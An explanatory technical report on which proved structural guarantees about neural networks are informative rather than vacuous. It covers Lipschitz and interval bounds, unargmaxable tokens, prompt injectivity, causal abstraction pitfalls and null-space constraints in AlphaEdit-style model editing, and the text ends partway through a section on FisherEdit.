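# Which structural guarantees about neural networks are informative rather than vacuous

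## What a structural guarantee says and how it can be empty

A structural guarantee is a proved statement about a neural network's weights, internal activations or architecture, offered as a limit on what the network does. Examples are "this update to the weights lies in a null space" and "this network is 10-Lipschitz". People want such proofs because testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof covers every input in a stated set. A guarantee is informative if it rules out some behavior that a trained network of the same kind could otherwise show. If it rules out none, it is vacuous, even though it is true.

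### The parts of a network and the measures used on them

The simplest neural networks alternate two operations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. First, a layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights, and usually adds a fixed vector, the bias. A nonlinearity then acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors between layers are called activations, and each entry is the value of one neuron.

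Language models use a more elaborate design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus all updates so far. Attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions, while feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that information has no other route between layers and positions. That paper and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) both credit this description to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A final matrix turns the last vector into logits, which are the network's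 scores for its possible outputs. The margin is the gap between the top two scores.

Two properties of a matrix matter for most guarantees. Its null space is the set of vectors it maps to zero. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A matrix can stretch some vectors a great deal and map others to zero, so neither property determines the other.

A Lipschitz bound extends the idea of a largest stretch to a whole network. It is a number K such that changing the input by d changes the output by at most K times d. For example, if K = 2 for the margin and the margin at some input is 3, no change to that input smaller than 1.5 can alter the top-scoring output. Any number larger than K is also a Lipschitz bound, and the smallest one that works is the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing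 the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two layers with a ReLU between them, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. In practice, people compute upper bounds instead.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their separate constants. The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, and that of ReLU is 1, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's constant. This is the upper bound that takes the least compute. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the trivial bound, but this report calls it the "product bound" because "trivial" has another use below.

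An interval bound starts from a lowest and highest value for each input and computes a lowest and highest value for each neuron, layer by layer, through to the outputs. If one quantity lies in [a, b] and another in [c, d], their sum lies in [a + c, b + d] and their difference in [a − d, b − c].

### One form for all of them

Guarantees of these kinds share the form "for every input in a set D, property P holds". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, in which a network models an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. The network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and speeds and outputs one of five advisories. In one of the engineers' nine properties, D is the set of situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching,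 and P is that the advisory is not "clear of conflict". For robustness, D is every input within a small distance of a given input, and P is that the output stays close to the output for that given input.

In structural guarantees, P often concerns something inside the network. "Every vector in this subspace goes to zero under this matrix" has the right form, but D is a set of activations and P does not involve the network's output. Connecting the guarantee to the network's behavior takes a further argument.

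### Where the word "vacuous" comes from

Logicians call a general statement vacuously true when nothing satisfies its condition. In a room without phones, "every phone in this room is switched off" and "every phone in this room is switched on" are both true.

Engineers met the same problem in model checking, a family of automatic methods for deciding whether a hardware or software design meets a formal specification. A design that never issues a request, perhaps because of a wiring mistake, satisfies the specification "every request is eventually followed by a grant" regardless of how it handles requests. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, Beer and colleagues identified this kind of pass and gave an efficient way to detect it, and Kupferman and Vardi then formally defined a formula as holding vacuously if some part of it has no effect on the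 outcome. Detecting such passes matters in practice because, as Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out, most tools supply no evidence for a positive answer, so a success can hide an error in the model or the specification.

Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the check in a way that carries over well to neural networks. A property is suspicious if an engineer can strengthen it without making it fail. In the example above, "followed by a grant" could become "followed by something impossible" and the specification would still pass. A related check, coverage, changes the design instead of the specification. If the specification still passes, it did not constrain the changed part.

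Commercial model checkers now check for vacuity as a standard step. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which engineers did not regard all the detected cases as problems. That seems reasonable, since an engineer who has deliberately disabled a feature expects the rules about it to pass vacuously.

Neural network verification is open to the same mistake. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as answering "No" if some input meets both an input specification and an unsafe output specification, and "Yes" otherwise. An input specification that no input can meet therefore gets a "Yes" for any network. A user could plausibly write such a specification by accident. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the standard specification language makes users negate general statements by hand, and that a robustness property that takes one line in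 mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in that language.

A further complication with trained systems is that the specification may have helped produce the behavior. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) studies agents trained with a temporal-logic specification as a guide. An agent can satisfy the specification even if part of the formula had no effect on what it learned, so the paper examines whether changing the specification changes what the agents learn.

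### Four tests

The four tests below are a provisional way to compare guarantees, not an established standard. "Vacuous" here has a broader meaning than in logic, and also covers the other ways a true statement about a network can be useless.

A guarantee is informative only if it is tighter than the trivial bound, which is the limit anyone could state without examining the network. For a classifier's error rate, the trivial bound is 100 percent. Some well-known bounds on error for new data are higher than that, so they don't rule out any error rate.

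A guarantee offers no protection if its premises don't hold for the trained network. Proofs about networks commonly assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers also work on a translated copy of the network, in a file format that lacks a formal definition of what its operations compute. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that a verifier bounds a sum by adding the terms in its own order, and concludes that the result is not sound in practice in the general case. The deployed system may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

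A reader also learns nothing from a guarantee that would hold for any weights. For example, "the outputs of this ReLU are never negative" is true however the network is trained. The weights to compare with are those an unconstrained layer could have. Luo and colleagues describe ways of building a layer so that its matrix is orthogonal, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whatever values training gives the parameters. That guarantee is still informative, because an ordinary layer of the same size could stretch its input by any factor.

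The last test is whether the guarantee constrains the network's outputs on inputs it will meet in use. A proved fact about one layer's activations may make no difference to the output after later layers have processed them. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will meet in operation are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of them. Proofs usually cover a small region around each training example instead, which leaves open how the network behaves between those regions.

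### A network with two hidden neurons

A small network shows how true statements about the same weights can differ in what they rule out. Let f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where x is a single number, W₁ is the column (1, 1) and W₂ is the row (1, −1). Both hidden neurons receive x and output max(0, x), so the network's output is their difference, which is 0 for every input.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound for this network without accounting for the cancellation. The spectral norm of W₁ is √2, because it maps a number of size 1 to a vector of length √2. The spectral norm of W₂ is also √2, which it reaches on vectors in the direction (1, −1). ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. The product bound is therefore √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 0.

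To compute an interval bound, let x range over [−1, 1]. Each hidden neuron has the range [−1, 1] before the ReLU and [0, 1] after it. The output is the first neuron minus the second, so its computed range is [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1], even though the true output is always 0.

The third approach starts from the null space of W₂, which contains exactly the vectors whose two entries are equal. The hidden vector is always (r, r), so it lies in that null space, and the output is exactly 0 for every x. This argument needs both the null space of W₂ and the fact that W₁ sends every input into it. Any nonzero row of two numbers has a one-dimensional null space, so practically all weights give W₂ one, and its existence alone constrains nothing.

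Changing the weights makes the difference clearer. The table compares the original network with two others, again for inputs in [−1, 1].

| W₁ | W₂ | What the network computes | Product bound | True Lipschitz constant | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 only |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | x | 2 | 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| (100, 1) | (0.01, −1) | 0 | 100.01 | 0 | [−1, 1] | 0 only |

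The network in the second row copies its input to its output, yet it has the same product bound and the same interval bound as the network that ignores its input. The null-space argument does distinguish the two, because it fails for the second network. When x is 1, that network's hidden vector is (1, 0), which W₂ does not map to zero. In the third row, multiplying one neuron's incoming weight by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product bound about fiftyfold. Kuang and colleagues proved more generally that any ReLU network has equivalent forms with arbitrarily large product bounds.

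The product bound is loose here because the worst cases of the two layers do not coincide. In the first network, W₁ produces vectors along (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the direction that W₂ stretches most, (1, −1). Scaman and Virmaux showed that the bound is exact only if the direction in which one layer stretches most, after passing through the nonlinearity, matches the direction that the next layer stretches most. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) makes the same observation and corrects the bound with a factor of at most 1 that estimates how well the directions align.

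Interval bounds lose the same information in a different way, called the dependency problem. They treat a quantity that appears several times in a calculation as several independent quantities, as *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) explains. The computed range [−1, 1] allows for one hidden neuron being at 1 while the other is at 0, although the two are always equal. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same problem affects estimates of slopes. For a network that always outputs zero, the estimated slope at 0 is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

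Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method is a partial repair. It examines consecutive layers in pairs and lets the ReLU scale each neuron by any factor from 0 to 1. On the first network its formula gives 1, which is better than 2 but still not 0, because the worst case has one neuron on and the other off. Another partial repair carries formulas forward instead of numbers. In an example from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), two neurons hold 2x + 3y and x + y. Subtracting these formulas gives x + 2y, with a range of [6, 16], which is tighter than the range from plain intervals. For the two-neuron network, the same method gives x − x = 0 on inputs from 0 to 1. Below 0 both neurons are off, so treating the two cases separately recovers the exact answer.

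All three original statements are true, but only the null-space argument is tight, because it uses how the two layers fit together, while the other two summarize each layer separately and then combine the summaries. How the layers fit together is easy to see with two neurons, but finding it in a trained model can take months of study. Compact proofs are an attempt to turn that kind of understanding into shorter or tighter proofs.

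The looser statements can still be useful. Since f(0) = 0, the product bound implies that the output stays between −2 and 2 on these inputs, which is enough for a user who only needs to know that it never reaches 3. Neither the product bound nor the interval bound helps a user who needs the output to stay below 0.5.

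## Theorems that hold for almost any weights

Some structural guarantees follow from a network's architecture alone, so we can state them before training, and they hold whatever the network learns. Many have exceptions, but randomly drawn weights hit one with probability zero, which is what "almost any" means here. As with the orthogonal layers described earlier, such a guarantee can only rule out what a different architecture would allow, but it sometimes suggests a calculation on the trained weights that gives a more specific answer.

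### Tokens that can never come first

A language model's final matrix, the unembedding, has one row for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the model's last vector, plus a bias in some models. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the last vector has only hundreds or thousands of entries, so the model can't produce most combinations of logits. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) gives an example with four tokens and vectors of two numbers, where only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the tokens can occur. Other weights would change which rankings are possible, but not how many.

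A token is "unargmaxable" if it comes first in none of the possible rankings, so a model that always picks the top-scoring token can never produce it. Demeter and colleagues proved in 2020 that, without biases, a token is unargmaxable if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.

Suppose five tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.1, 0.1). If the network's last vector is (a, b), their logits are a, −a, b, −b and 0.1a + 0.1b. The fifth token's vector equals 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1), and these coefficients are positive and add up to 1. Its logit is therefore always a weighted average of the first three, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Even a last vector of (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the fifth token's vector, gives that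 token a logit of only 0.2, while the first and third tokens get 1.

A third dimension could let the fifth token score highest. If its vector were (0.1, 0.1, 1) and the others had 0 as their third entry, it would score highest whenever the last vector was (0, 0, 1). A bias of 0.5 on the fifth token would also work, but only when a and b are both small. Without either change, a model that samples from its probabilities could still produce the fifth token, but with a probability of at most one half, because some other token always scores at least as high.

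The architecture guarantees that some rankings are impossible, but not that any particular token can never rank first. Grivas and colleagues tested this on trained weights by searching, for each token, for a last vector that would rank it first. A quick search started from the token's own vector and, whenever another token won, reflected the vector across the boundary between the two. If that failed, a slower exact method either found such a vector or proved that none existed.

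They ran this check on 7 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and 143 translation models. They found unargmaxable tokens in 13 models, all translation models from a single collection of 32. Nearly all the tokens were stray characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. Translation systems usually keep several candidate outputs instead of always taking the top token, and the study did not settle whether unargmaxable tokens matter in that case.

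For 10,000 tokens with random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. The 13 models with unargmaxable tokens had 512 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The affected tokens were mostly rare, which suggests that training had left their vectors in positions that made them unargmaxable.

### How many sets of documents an embedding can return

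Many search systems have a similar bottleneck. They turn each document and query into a vector, called an embedding, and return the k documents whose embeddings have the largest dot products with the query's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many dimensions the embeddings need for every possible set of k documents to be returned by some query.

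Their proof assumes vectors of length 1 and a margin: each document in the right set must outscore every other document by at least 2γ. Take two different sets, and pick a document i that is only in the first and a document j that is only in the second. The first set's query scores i above j by 2γ, and the second set's query does the reverse. The difference between the two queries therefore has a dot product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two document vectors. That second difference has length at most 2, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions gives

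number of sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a system needs at least 425 dimensions to be able to return every possible set of 100 documents from a million, and at least 3,296 for every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096 dimensions.

This theorem depends on the margin. Without it, four dimensions are enough to return every pair from any number of documents. One construction gives each document its own angle t and the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. For documents at angles r and s, the expression (1 − cos(t − r))(1 − cos(t − s)) is zero at those two angles and positive at all others. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus a dot product with the document's vector, so the query vector with the opposite sign ranks exactly those two documents first. As the documents crowd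 together, the gaps in score become so small that rounding would eventually erase them, so in practice the theorem is a limit on precision as much as on dimension.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each document lists things one person likes, and each query asks who likes a given thing. Two people match each query, and the 1,000 queries cover nearly all the possible pairs of 46 people. The full version adds almost 50,000 other people. Leading embedding models struggled to place even a fifth of the right documents in their top 100. When the test included only the 46 relevant documents, the best model still placed fewer than 60 percent of the right ones in its top two.

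The numbers don't support attributing these failures to the theorem. The volume argument applies to any collection of sets, and for 1,000 sets with γ = 0.1 it requires only 3 dimensions. When an optimizer chose the vectors freely, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-document version, while the embedding models had between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues conclude that the models must have other weaknesses. Further training on similar questions barely helped, but Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every query correctly when reading all 46 documents at once. The theorem also doesn't identify which sets a given system will miss, and it doesn't apply when users can tolerate a few mistakes.

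### Recovering the prompt from the last vector

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the function from a prompt to a transformer's vector at the last position is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different vectors. This holds even though parts of a transformer lose information when considered separately. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts the average entry from a vector, so adding 1 to every entry beforehand doesn't change the result.

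The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last vectors as a function of the model's weights. If the activation functions are smooth enough, this function is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. GELU is smooth enough, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, much as a polynomial that isn't constantly zero has finitely many roots. So one example of weights that separate the two prompts is enough to show that almost all weights do. If the prompts differ in the last token, the example uses weights that switch off the layers, leaving only the token's own vector plus its position vector. If they differ earlier, it uses weights that make an attention head attend to the first difference. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length,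 so the weights that fail to separate some pair still have probability zero.

After any fixed number of training steps, the probability that the weights have landed on one of these exceptions and produced a collision is still zero. The proof shows that a step of gradient descent is an analytic map. The step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one with no volume.

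The theorem assumes exact real numbers, and on a computer its conclusion is false for long enough prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 possible tokens and a last vector of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that vector has 2 to the power 65,536 possible values. Once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, well within the model's limit, there are more possible prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a vector, though nobody is likely to come across such a pair by accident.

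A second gap is that the theorem sets no minimum distance between different vectors. Two vectors that differ only in the fortieth decimal place satisfy it, but no one could tell them apart in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran 100,000 prompts through six language models, measured the distances between about 5 billion pairs, and counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a harder test on two small models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. These measurements supply the minimum distance that the theorem lacks, but only for the prompts tested.

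Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt. It works from left to right, running the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the vectors at all positions, not just the last. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only for inputs that are real sequences of tokens, not for arbitrary vectors.

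This result is informative about privacy, because a company that stores a model's activations is in effect storing what its users wrote. It is much less informative about behavior, because a vector can contain a fact that the model never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a copy of a language model with one added neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Anyone who reads the copy's activations can recover the gender from this neuron, but the neuron affects nothing else in the model, so the copy produces the same outputs as the original on every input.

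Injectivity also holds for randomly initialized weights, so it can't be evidence that the model has learned anything. If a researcher fails to find some fact about the prompt in the last vector, the theorem implies that the fact was there in some form, but not that a later layer could extract it.

### Attention without the rest of the transformer

*Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves a well-known theorem with almost the opposite implication. In a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at different positions become nearly identical as depth increases. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of these vectors approaches rank one.

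The collapse happens because attention takes averages. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 1, and each gives weight 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. After one layer they hold 0.25 and 0.75, and after two layers 0.375 and 0.625, so the gap halves with each layer. In a real attention layer, the weights depend on the vectors. As the vectors become more alike, the weights become more equal and the averaging removes more of the remaining difference. The rate of shrinking therefore increases with depth, which is why the collapse is "doubly exponential".

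Real transformers don't meet the premise, because they have feed-forward blocks between the attention layers and a residual stream that acts as a skip connection, carrying vectors past each layer. With skip connections, a layer whose attention output is zero passes every vector on unchanged, so no theorem can guarantee collapse for all weights. Rank collapse is therefore vacuous as a guarantee about a trained transformer, but it is informative for someone designing an architecture because it gives a reason to keep the skip connections.

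### Matching any network to any algorithm

Injectivity has a less welcome consequence for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Researchers often want to show that a network implements a particular algorithm, and the causal abstraction framework makes this claim precise. Suppose the algorithm computes an intermediate value, such as whether two shapes are the same. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the part of the activations thought to hold this value from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

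The value is rarely stored in a few dedicated neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and swap some of those coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any network matches any algorithm. The theorem has five assumptions:

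- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as text can.
- Every layer is injective, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved a property like the second assumption, and the 2025 paper includes its own proof for transformers at initialization. The third assumption would fail for a model with unargmaxable tokens, but Sutter and colleagues cite the results of Grivas and colleagues as evidence that this is rare. So the assumptions are realistic, apart from rounding, which makes the result troubling. If each input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do after the swap, and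 choose activations that produce that answer, so all the computation the researcher hoped to find in the network can take place in the map.

Experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. One task uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate value records the order in which the names appear. A flexible nonlinear map reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on randomly initialized language models, even though these models can't do the task and don't meet the fifth assumption. On a task about comparing pairs of objects, the most complex map passed 80 percent on an untrained network.

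However, accuracy stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map for one of the three algorithms tried on the comparison task. In the sentence task, a map trained on one set of names failed on sentences with new names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, focus their reply on this second limit. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Putnam and Searle that loose definitions would let almost any physical system count as running almost any program. They accept that every such network "implements" every such algorithm in a minimal sense, but they think a good explanation also has to predict what the network does on inputs not used to fit the map. They also say that the required maps proved impossible to learn in the experiments, but this is true only for the one algorithm that stayed near 50 percent.

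The more common reply is to allow only linear maps, which makes the test somewhat informative. With a linear map, interchange accuracy on the sentence task rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, so the test could at least fail. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this option but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that interchange accuracy with linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can do part of the task itself.

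*Parasite Features*, the later paper with the unconnected neuron, shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer holds two numbers: g, which is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and n. The network outputs the verb "are" if n is positive and "is" if n is negative, regardless of g. All the subjects are singular, so n is always −1. We can rewrite the layer in the coordinates u = g and v = n − g, which is an invertible linear map. In a masculine sentence, u is −1 and v is 0. Replacing u with the value 1 from a feminine sentence gives n = v + u = 1, so the network outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = −3, so the network still outputs "is". Every swap between the genders supports the false claim that feminine subjects take plural verbs in this network.

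The paper proves that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs by some feature, another direction controls the output, and the groups are compact enough compared with the distances involved. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In Pythia-1b, a small language model, the researchers found a map that made gender appear to control the verb. They also found a map in Llama-3.1-8B for a more plausible hypothesis, that the model tracks a carried 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. Deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

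Restricting the maps therefore makes causal abstraction falsifiable but not reliable. Another check in the paper is to see where ordinary inputs lie before any swap. For a feature the model actually uses, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, the sentences already lie in the region that produces their own verb. In the gender example, however, the sentences all lie on the same side.

### Scores that random networks also get

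Running the same analysis on a network with random weights is an easy way to test whether a result depends on training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item stands for a recognizable concept. To score each item, a language model describes the text that activates it, then tries to use that description to pick out the tokens that activate it.

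The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models a fresh random vector for every token. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in smaller models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones.

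A high average score is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. The dictionary items may only reflect patterns in the text, which random layers largely preserve. Heap and colleagues were able to distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how many different tokens activate each item. Most items in random models responded to one token or a few at every depth, but items in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

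## Null-space constraints on weight edits

A null-space constraint is a condition that an engineer imposes on a change to a trained model, whereas the theorems above follow from an architecture. Most changes would violate the constraint, so it is informative, unlike the vacuous guarantee that a ReLU's outputs are never negative.

Null-space constraints are best known for their use in model editing, which changes some of a language model's weights to replace a fact, such as who runs a company, without retraining. Each edit can damage other facts, and the damage builds up over thousands of edits. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed a projection to prevent this and offered a proof that it leaves the edited model's output on protected knowledge unchanged. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, according to NUS Computing's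 *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects*. Later studies mostly confirm that the method works at the scale of the original tests, but they cast doubt on whether the proof explains why.

### What an exact constraint guarantees

Editors of this kind treat part of each feed-forward block as a memory. The block's first matrix and nonlinearity turn the vector at a token position into a key k. Its second matrix W turns the key into a value Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. For a prompt about where the latest Olympic Games took place, the key encodes the question and the value encodes the answer. To change the answer, the editor adds an update D to W so that (W + D)k is close to a value that encodes the new answer.

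Let K₀ be the matrix whose columns are the keys of all the facts to keep. If an edit D to the weights W satisfies DK₀ = 0, then (W + D)K₀ = WK₀, so the layer's outputs on those keys don't change, however large D is. The same holds for any linear combination of those keys, because D maps it to zero too.

AlphaEdit changes five layers of Llama-3-8B. If the constraints on all five were exact, and the lists included a prompt's keys at every token position, the edit could not change the model's answer to that prompt. The earliest edited layer would give its old output, so the next would receive its old keys and also give its old output, and so on up to the logits. If the lists covered only some positions, an edit could alter the vectors at the others, and attention could carry the change to the covered positions.

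The key for any other prompt has a part inside the span of the listed keys and a part outside it. D has no effect on the inside part, but the constraint does not limit its effect on the outside part. A paraphrase of a protected question produces a somewhat different key, so the constraint protects the paraphrase only to the extent that its key stays inside the span. The new fact's key must also have a part outside the span, because otherwise D would map it to zero and the edit would do nothing.

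### How AlphaEdit computes an update

Nobody can list everything a model knows, so AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. Because this gives K₀ 100,000 columns, the method works with the smaller square matrix K₀K₀ᵀ, which has the same left null space. If xᵀK₀ = 0, then xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ = 0, multiplying on the right by x shows that the squared length of K₀ᵀx is zero, so xᵀK₀ = 0.

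The eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the listed keys' squared components along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means that no listed key has a component in that direction. AlphaEdit collects the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix U and forms the projector P = UUᵀ, which keeps a vector's components along those eigenvectors and removes the rest. Then PK₀ = 0, so every update of the form D = ΔP satisfies DK₀ = 0.

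Among these updates, AlphaEdit chooses the one that minimizes

|DK₁ − R|² + |DKₚ|² + |D|²,

where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between the values they should have and the values they have now. Kₚ holds the keys of facts from earlier edits, and the last term discourages large updates. Setting the derivative to zero, with DP = D, gives

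D(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP.

Multiplying on the right by the inverse of the bracket gives the update in closed form:

D = RK₁ᵀP(K₁K₁ᵀP + KₚKₚᵀP + I)⁻¹.

With one new fact and no earlier edits, the formula is easier to read. Let k be the new key, r the desired change in its value, s the squared length of Pk, and λ the weight on the |D|² term, which is 1 above. Then

D = r(Pk)ᵀ/(s + λ),

and the edited layer makes a fraction s/(s + λ) of the desired change. If λ = 1 and s = 9, it makes 90 percent of the change, but if s = 0.1, it makes only 9 percent.

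The size of D is |r|√s/(s + λ), which can't exceed |r|/(2√λ) for any key. This limit is half of |r| when λ = 1 and 158 times |r| when λ = 0.00001. The limit on the update's size therefore comes from the penalty, since the projector restricts only the update's direction.

### Leakage through an approximate null space

The proof needs some eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ to be exactly zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that this matrix usually has full rank, so none are. This is unsurprising in Llama-3-8B, where 100,000 keys share a space of 14,336 dimensions. When the matrix has full rank, its exact null space contains only the zero vector, so only the zero update satisfies the constraint.

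AlphaEdit avoids this by treating small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.01, and Liu and colleagues give 0.02. With either cutoff, the update no longer satisfies DK₀ = 0.

Suppose an edit lies along a single direction whose eigenvalue is 0.01. The listed keys have a total squared length of 0.01 in that direction, so the edit changes the layer's outputs on them by √0.01 = 0.1 times its own size. If 2,000 edits of equal size all change the outputs in the same direction, the total change is 200 times the size of one edit. If they change the outputs in unrelated directions, the total grows with the square root of the number of edits and is about 4.5 times the size of one edit.

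A weaker guarantee survives. For any cutoff τ,

|DK₀| ≤ √τ |D|,

where D can be the sum of all the updates so far. With a cutoff of 0.02, the leak is at most 0.14 times the size of the accumulated update. The premises of this statement do hold for trained networks, apart from rounding, but it is informative only if something else keeps D small.

Liu and colleagues measured AlphaEdit's leak on Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing editors. The leak grew steadily, whereas an exact constraint would have kept it at zero. It often exceeded the leak of MEMIT, an older editor with no null-space guarantee. MEMIT includes |DK₀|² in the quantity it minimizes, so it penalizes leakage in every direction. AlphaEdit blocks the directions with the largest eigenvalues and drops this penalty for the others.

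BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty inside AlphaEdit and recomputes the projector every 1,000 edits to cover facts from earlier edits. Removing the penalty cut BetaEdit's success rate on Llama-3-8B after 5,000 CounterFact edits from 89 percent to zero. The paper also proves, for MEMIT-style updates, that accounting for earlier edits makes the accumulated update smaller, provided no two updates point in opposing directions. By the inequality above, a smaller accumulated update lowers the upper bound on the leak.

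### What keeps the edited model stable

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's projector on Llama-3-8B is close to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The projector blocks only the few dozen directions with eigenvalues above the cutoff. Blocking them could still prevent most of the damage, because the listed keys have their largest components along those directions.

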